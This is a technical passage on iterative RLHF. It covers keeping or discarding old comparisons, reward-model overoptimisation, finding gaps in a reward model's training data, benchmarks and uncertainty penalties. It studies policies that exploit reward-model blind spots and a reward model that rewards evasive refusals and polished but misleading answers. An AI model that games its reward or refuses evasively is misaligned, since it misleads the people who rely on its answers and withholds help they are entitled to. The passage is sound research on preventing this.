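| Comparisons | Newest round only; a sample from every round, equal in size to one round; all rounds | All rounds worked best, and the sample was slightly better than the newest round |
| Reward models | Newest; average of all scores; lowest of all scores; average of all weights | Averaging scores or weights gave no clear improvement with 70 million parameters |
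| Policy | Restart from the original; start partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy; continue from the latest | Restarting was the most reliable |

To track overoptimisation, the researchers plotted true reward against the policy's divergence from the original policy, measured in nats. At 200 nats, a typical response is about e²⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the original policy. The ratio is this large because it multiplies across tokens. In a response of 256 tokens, the maximum length, each token is only about 2.2 times as likely on average.

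After a single round of training, true reward collapsed at divergences above about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds that each restarted from the original policy, true reward stayed positive at high divergence, whichever comparisons the researchers kept. Keeping all of them worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

That advantage may come mostly from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the full collection was four times as large as either the newest round's comparisons or the equal-sized sample. With the amount of data held equal, including older comparisons helped only slightly. Wolf and colleagues likewise link the result to the earlier finding that reward models trained on more data are harder to overoptimise.

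Combining old reward models helped more when the models were larger. By the fourth round, using the average or lowest score from models with 160 million parameters worked almost as well as keeping all the comparisons. The disadvantage is that every old reward model must then score each response during policy training.

Continuing training from the latest policy was riskier. Some runs overoptimised early and never recovered, and average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting partway between the old starting point and the trained policy led to steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs still did not recover. Once a policy stops writing good responses, the judge has few to choose from, so better judgments may not bring them back. Restarting avoids this problem but discards any useful progress the policy has made.

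For most methods, gains diminished after about three rounds. By then, the learned reward model's scores were close to the true scores on the responses the policy usually wrote, so another round had less to correct. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. The models were small and the simulated judge was consistent, so gains may diminish at a different point for commercial models with human judges.

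The averages also hid some errors. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and true scores, after adjusting both to the same average and spread. As the policy moved far from the original, the distributions became less alike in every round, even when the average scores were close. This test can also miss errors, because a reward model could produce the right distribution of scores but give the high scores to the wrong responses.

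### When new comparisons replace one error with another

New comparisons let judges see the behaviour that the last reward model overrated, but the next reward model must also be able to represent the pattern in those judgments. In the earlier example, the first round compared answers with at most three warning signs. The resulting reward model adds half a point for every sign, which leads the policy to list about twenty. Suppose true reward stops rising at four signs and then falls by a quarter of a point for each further sign.

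In the second round, judges compare answers with 15 to 25 warning signs and prefer the shorter lists. If the developer trains the same kind of reward model on these comparisons alone, it will subtract a quarter of a point for every sign. The next policy will list no signs, and judges in the third round will prefer answers that include them again. Training this kind of reward model on both rounds does not solve the problem. It changes the score by a fixed amount per sign, so unless that amount is zero, the highest score goes to answers with either no signs or as many as possible.

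A more flexible reward model could learn that additional signs help in short lists and hurt in long ones. But no judge has compared a three-sign answer with a twenty-sign answer, so the comparisons form two unconnected groups, and the reward model could still score the long list higher. Comparing responses from the old and new policies would connect the groups. Anthropic often had several policies available to workers at once, which allowed such comparisons. Bai and colleagues did this partly to track progress and partly to keep the data diverse, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

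Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse how retraining can reinforce an error. A policy exploits a reward model's blind spots, and its responses then become the data for the next reward model. In small simulations, true quality was especially likely to fall when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the judge's preferences. Increasing its capacity could substantially improve standard repeated training.

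Their remedy makes the policy take future retraining into account. In its simplest form, it adds to a response's learned reward r a correction proportional to

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is the response's true value and ‖∇r‖ measures how strongly a small change in the reward model's weights would affect its score. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones, before retraining has had a chance to do so. Since U is unknown in practice, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from successive versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the policy treats it as probably still overrated.

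They tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps and comparing it with a standard version on 817 questions about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 54.6 per cent of the comparisons, but 374 of the 817 were ties. A version that calculated the correction using the training judge won 63.2 per cent, but it had information that the standard method lacked. The test supports the correction but does not show whether the standard model became worse as training continued.

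These results are compatible with the improvement that Wolf and colleagues found over repeated rounds. In the Llama experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained only the reward model's final layer, so new comparisons could not change the features it used.

Repeated training can also make a policy too narrow even when every verdict is correct. Chen, He and colleagues also study identity preference optimisation over repeated rounds, with each new policy supplying the responses used to calculate average win rates. In the headache example, if the sampler writes misdiagnoses 80 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between asking questions first and giving advice with warnings, the average win rates of the two good answers differ by about 5 percentage points, because both nearly always beat the misdiagnosis. If the next policy writes only the two good answers, equally often, the difference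 rises to 23 points. Training then favours the better answer more strongly, and the following round contains fewer examples of the other.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that when updates are aggressive and most responses are sampled from the current policy, this feedback can concentrate the policy on extreme solutions if preferences have a strong consistent order. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can oscillate instead of settling. They also identify settings that guarantee stability. Their proofs concern policies trained directly on comparisons, but a reward model that learns from such a policy's responses would also get less varied responses in each round.

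### Keeping or discarding old comparisons

As a policy improves, poor responses become rare in new comparisons. Suppose the misdiagnosis makes up 10 per cent of the first policy's responses and becomes ten times rarer with each round. Judges compare 10,000 random pairs in each of four rounds. The table shows how many misdiagnoses the fourth reward model's training data would contain under the three ways of keeping data that Wolf and colleagues tested.

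| Comparisons used in the fourth round | Number of pairs | Expected misdiagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 10,000 | 2 |
| Equal sample from every round | 10,000 | 556 |
| All rounds | 40,000 | 2,222 |

A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons would have almost no evidence that the misdiagnosis is bad. The next policy might then start making it again, especially if developers restart training from the original policy, which made it 10 per cent of the time.

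Anthropic's online dataset contained no red-teaming comparisons, so a reward model trained on it alone would have learned only about helpfulness. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, meaning they usually preferred the more harmful response. The researchers avoided this problem in the final reward model by keeping the older red-teaming data.

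Old comparisons also have disadvantages. Wolf and colleagues note that the compute needed to train on all of them grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The newest round also makes up a shrinking share of the data, although its responses are the most like those the policy now produces. If every round is the same size, that share is a quarter in the fourth round and a tenth in the tenth.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses this imbalance by giving more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to write. The method needs no new labels, and it produced more accurate reward models and better policies on summarisation and chatbot data. However, it gives little weight to behaviour that the policy has abandoned, so it has some of the same effect as discarding old comparisons.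 Reweighting also cannot make up for a lack of comparisons covering new behaviour.

Combining old data with comparisons between policies may be a better compromise. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models trained on first-round preference data, on comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one, and on both. Training on both led to better policies than training on either alone. With only the comparisons between policies, the reward model itself became slightly worse. The first-round labels came from the original reward model, so the experiment does not test whether keeping old human verdicts helps.

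Old human verdicts can also preserve mistakes in the instructions that judges followed. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic trained a baseline model using human harmlessness labels from its earlier project. The model's harmlessness ratings fell in the later stages of training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. Judges were now told to prefer thoughtful responses, but the reward model had learned from older verdicts that probably favoured evasion. Developers who keep old comparisons for their coverage of bad behaviour may therefore need people to judge some of those pairs again under the new instructions.

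## Finding and filling the gaps in a reward model's data

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. If the same query scheme chose both sets of pairs, the test has the same gaps as the training data. A larger test set of this kind measures accuracy more precisely but can't show what the reward model gets wrong in those gaps.

Suppose a developer always sends the judge the two answers that an existing reward model rates highest. For the headache question, these are nearly always the answer that asks questions first and the answer that gives advice with warnings. The table shows two new reward models that fit the resulting data equally well.

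| Answer | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | −4 | −4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice with warnings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions first | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both models predict the judge's choice on 73 per cent of held-out pairs, the best any model can do when the responses are so closely matched. But a policy trained with model B would learn to recommend leftover prescription drugs. A few misdiagnoses in the test set might not expose the problem either. If 10 of 1,000 held-out pairs included a misdiagnosis and model B got all 10 wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 1 percentage point, less than the test's standard error of 1.4 points.

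Filtering can also create the same gap in the training and test data. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so both sets lacked near-ties.

### Testing on pairs from another source

A more demanding test uses pairs chosen by a different rule from the one that chose the training pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar trained reward models on the best response from each batch, paired with an independent random one, in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026). They tested the models on synthetic comparisons spread evenly over all the responses. With little training data, larger batches gave higher accuracy because the winners stood out more clearly. But with 131,072 pairs, batches of two beat batches of eight by up to 10 percentage points, because large batches had concentrated the comparisons on the best responses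 and left too few among the rest.

On prompts from UltraFeedback, smaller batches caught up with larger ones but did not overtake them. The researchers suggest that the test covered the responses less evenly. If they used the best-against-random pairs that Tunstall and colleagues introduced, the test emphasized top answers just as the training data did, so it could not fully reveal the harm.

A developer can also look for a mismatch between training and test pairs before collecting any test verdicts. In their earlier work on what comparisons recover, Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity. For two possible reward functions, it compares how much their score gaps differ on the training pairs and on the test pairs:

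connectivity = the lowest value of (average squared difference on training pairs / average squared difference on test pairs),

taken over all the functions that the reward model could represent. A value near zero means that two functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test pairs, as models A and B do. If the reward model learns a separate score for each response, connectivity corresponds to λ₂, the eigenvalue that measures how well a comparison graph holds together.

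Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, which emphasise safety, produced the least accurate models. But PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, so connectivity does not reliably rank datasets by accuracy. In synthetic tests, low connectivity predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, so the measure is more useful for identifying poor datasets than for confirming good ones. It also can't detect a feature that the reward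 model fails to represent.

Benchmarks can expose errors because their pairs are constructed differently from the training pairs. Bai and colleagues' reward model was 86 per cent accurate on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it was confidently wrong on three, each time rating a polished, misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the worst example by hand. The training data contained only answers by language models, so held-out data from the same source would probably not have included such an answer.

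*RMGAP* (2026) keeps correctness constant and varies the style that a user wants. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response in 70 per cent of pairs. Tests that compare correct answers with incorrect ones could miss this weakness, although some of the errors may come from differences too subtle for any reward model to judge well.

A good benchmark score is also an incomplete guide to how well a reward model will work in policy training. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted best-of-16 results better than it predicted reinforcement learning results. One reason they identify is that even a high-scoring reward model often produced a worse policy if it started from a different language model than the policy did. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers recommend copying the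 training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs, which may differ greatly from a benchmark's answers. For reward models that adapt to individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after policy training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, which is too few to establish that any of the benchmarks is useful for predicting those results.

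### Looking for weak regions

Breaking accuracy down by score can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the overall figure. Bai and colleagues selected held-out comparisons in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons of good responses would address only the shortage of data.

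Comparing the reward model's predicted accuracy with its actual accuracy helps to separate these explanations. If both are 60 per cent for the pairs in a band, the responses may simply be close in quality. If the predicted accuracy is 80 per cent and the actual accuracy is 60, the model's scores are wrong there. The same check on low-scoring responses would test how the model handles poor answers, provided the held-out data contain enough of them. But bands based on the model's own scores can mislead, because model B would put the misdiagnosis in the top band. Using scores from a separate judge would avoid that.

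Anthropic's test with two reward models, each trained on half the comparisons, can detect errors that depend on which verdicts each half received. A behaviour that appears in one comparison is in only one model's training data, so the two models may score it differently. If it appears in ten comparisons, the chance that all ten are in the same half is only 0.2 per cent, so the models are more likely to agree.

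The check needs no new labels, but each model is trained on only half the data. The spread of an ensemble's scores also needs no new labels and can be computed for any response the policy writes. Neither check detects errors that all the models share.

The most direct check is to ask people to compare the optimised policy's responses with an earlier policy's. Suppose the reward model predicts that the optimised policy will win 80 per cent of the time, but people prefer it only 60 per cent of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 20-point discrepancy would be clear.

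Bai and colleagues wanted to explain why their reward model had overestimated the online policy's gains. They recalculated its predictions by counting only which response scored higher, not by how much. The result barely changed, so exaggerated gaps between scores were not the main problem.

Fresh comparisons can show that a reward model has a fault without showing what the fault is. If the model misjudges a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of the new policy's responses, 100 comparisons will include about one example. Finding the cause requires more judgements of that behaviour. A fault that the policy has not yet learned to exploit may not appear at all.

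### Reserving labels for random pairs

A developer can use a selection rule to choose most of the pairs and choose the rest at random. With a budget of 10,000 labels, for example, the developer could use the rule to choose 9,000 pairs and pair the policy's responses at random for the other 1,000. If the developer divides the responses into ten equally common quality bands, the random pairs contain about 200 responses from each band. But the two responses in a pair can fall into 55 combinations of bands, so each combination gets few labels.

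| Random pairs that contain | Expected number among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At least one response from the bottom band | 190 |
| Two responses from the bottom three bands | 90 |
| One response from each of two particular bands | 20 |
| Two responses from the bottom band | 10 |

Twenty comparisons with evenly spaced opponents would measure a 73 per cent win rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Shared features let the reward model combine evidence from different bands, but comparisons between rare behaviours would still be scarce. If misdiagnoses and refusals each made up 1 per cent of responses, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs would contain a misdiagnosis, and an average of only 0.2 would compare a misdiagnosis with a refusal.

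Part of the reserve can also serve as a test set that the selection rule has not influenced. A test set of 500 random pairs would measure overall accuracy to within about 2 points and leave the other 500 for training. About 95 of the test pairs would include a response from the bottom band, which is enough to reveal a serious failure there.

Using 9,000 selected labels instead of 10,000 increases standard errors by only about 5 per cent, if the labels are equally informative. A larger reserve would cover the bands better, but the right share depends on how much the selection rule improves on random pairs and how harmful the errors the rule misses would be.

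The case for this kind of reserve is based mainly on argument rather than experiments. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that, in several cases, direct preference optimisation worked better with two random responses out of six than with the best and worst. This result supports using random pairs for policy training, but it doesn't test a mixed budget or the accuracy of a reward model.

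### Linking strong and weak responses

Developers can get more from labels by collecting them where the comparison graph is known to have gaps, meaning groups of responses that no comparisons connect. If most comparisons are between two good answers and a few are between two bad ones, comparisons between good and bad answers establish how far apart the two groups are. Comparisons kept from earlier rounds can supply some of these links, but not for new kinds of failure.

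As with a standing opponent, a link is less informative when the gap is very wide. If the developer used 300 labels to compare the questions-first answer with the misdiagnosis, there is about a 76 per cent chance that the questions-first answer would win every time, in which case the developer could not estimate the size of the gap. If the developer instead compared each answer with the refusal, using 150 labels for each comparison, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.7 points. But someone must first identify an answer of intermediate quality.

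Pukdee and colleagues tested a related fix on 16 synthetic items. To maximise connectivity, they changed how often each item appeared as the rejected response. This improved accuracy when the true reward gaps were large and poor connectivity was limiting the model. When the gaps were small, the verdicts were too noisy for better connections to help.

The best-of-N study also tested changes to the candidate pool. For a best-of-N winner paired with an independent response, the theory gives a learned gap between rare responses A and B of about

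(N − 1) × log(F(A)/F(B)),

where F is the share of the pool that is no better than the response. Suppose N is 4, a harmful response is better than 10 per cent of the pool, and an acceptable one is better than 50 per cent. The learned gap is 4.8 points. If the developer enlarges the pool by half with mediocre responses that fall between them, the gap rises to 6.9 points. The ranking becomes easier to learn, although neither response has changed in value. The size of a gap learned this way therefore partly reflects what else was in the pool.

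To test this on real prompts, the researchers varied how common responses in a chosen score range were, then paired the best response in each batch of four with a random one. On safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on school mathematics. The researchers tested the reward models directly on fixed comparisons, and the results support including weak responses when the model has to recognise harmful ones. The best mix differed between tasks, so a developer would need test pairs for the intended use to choose it.

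### Balancing and reweighting the data

A developer can also select existing pairs, rather than add labels, so that both small and large quality gaps are well represented. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, did this for ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge whether an AI agent has called software tools correctly. They scored each response by how closely its tool calls matched a known correct answer. They selected 30,000 pairs, favouring complex tasks while balancing the mix of score gaps and data sources.

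Replacing this procedure with random sampling lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark from 71.9 to 67.2 per cent. Balancing the gaps may explain only part of the difference, because the random sample also contained simpler tasks and a less even mix of sources. ToolRM also compares two responses directly, so the experiment doesn't show how balancing affects a model that scores each response separately. The gaps were easy to estimate because the tasks had known answers, which a developer would lack for open-ended advice.

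Policy experiments give some reason to keep pairs with a range of gaps. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), a policy trained on 5,000 pairs with large gaps satisfied 83.2 per cent of constraints on one benchmark, compared with 80.9 per cent for small gaps. But *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) warns that discarding small-gap pairs can harm policy training, even though large-gap pairs are easier to learn from.

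Reweighting changes how much each comparison contributes without changing which ones are in the data. Bai and colleagues had fewer harmlessness comparisons than helpfulness ones, and giving the harmlessness comparisons two or three times the weight improved average accuracy across the two kinds. Giving them ten times the weight increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent for the smallest reward model but only 1.5 per cent for the largest.

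Weights based on selection probabilities can correct for a query scheme's bias, but they cannot recover much information about pairs the scheme rarely chose. If each pool in the budget example has 16 responses, it has 120 possible pairs, and the random reserve gives each pair at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of selection. A developer could weight all 10,000 labels to imitate purely random selection, but almost all the weight would fall on the reserve, so the labels would provide only about as much information as 1,008 random pairs. Milder weights would keep more of the information from the selected pairs but leave more of the scheme's bias.

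A similar problem affects weights that adapt old comparisons to a new policy. Ackermann and colleagues, whose method worked well on summaries and chatbot answers, multiply the loss on a pair of responses A and B by

π(A)π(B) / (π₁(A)π₁(B)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses. If every token in two 100-token responses has become 5 per cent more likely, the pair's weight is about 17,300. A few such pairs can dominate training, and the method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this danger. A power of 0.1 would bring 17,300 down to 2.7, but the data would then match the current policy less closely.

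Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn how much weight to give each training comparison by measuring how it affects the loss on a small, trusted set. They weighted 155,577 Chatbot Arena comparisons to improve a half-billion-parameter reward model on science, mathematics and code. The weights reduced its loss on held-out comparisons by 15 per cent, to 0.578. The loss without them must therefore have been about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from giving both responses in every pair the same score. The method required 6,796 trusted comparisons from the target field, so the developer still had to obtain good labels where the original data were weak.

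### Penalising uncertain rewards

A developer who can't get new labels can discourage the policy from writing responses whose scores are uncertain. One method subtracts a multiple of an ensemble's standard deviation from its average score. Another, like Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, penalises responses whose features are poorly covered by the training data.

The table shows the effect of both penalties on the earlier three-member ensemble that overrated the refusal. The ensemble penalty is one standard deviation. The coverage penalty is 4/√(n + 1), where n is the number of past comparisons that varied the answer's distinctive feature.

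| Answer | True reward | Average score | With ensemble penalty | With coverage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | −4 | −6 | −8.4 | −6.9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 (0.17) |
| Advice with warnings | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Questions first | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 (0.21) |

The ensemble penalty makes the ranking worse. It lowers the score of the best answer, on which the ensemble members disagree, but not the score of the refusal, on which they all make the same mistake. The coverage penalty moves the response that asks questions first just above the refusal, but the refusal still ranks above advice with warnings. With a multiplier of 3 instead of 4, the refusal would remain first.

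Zhu and colleagues' proof supports coverage penalties when rewards are linear in known features. The evidence for ensemble-based caution is experimental. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, using the lowest score from the reward models of several rounds helped mainly when those models were larger.

A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation may also stop the policy from exploring a new and better kind of answer. Judges could compare some of the most heavily penalised responses with familiar ones of similar estimated quality to find out which of the penalised responses deserve higher scores.
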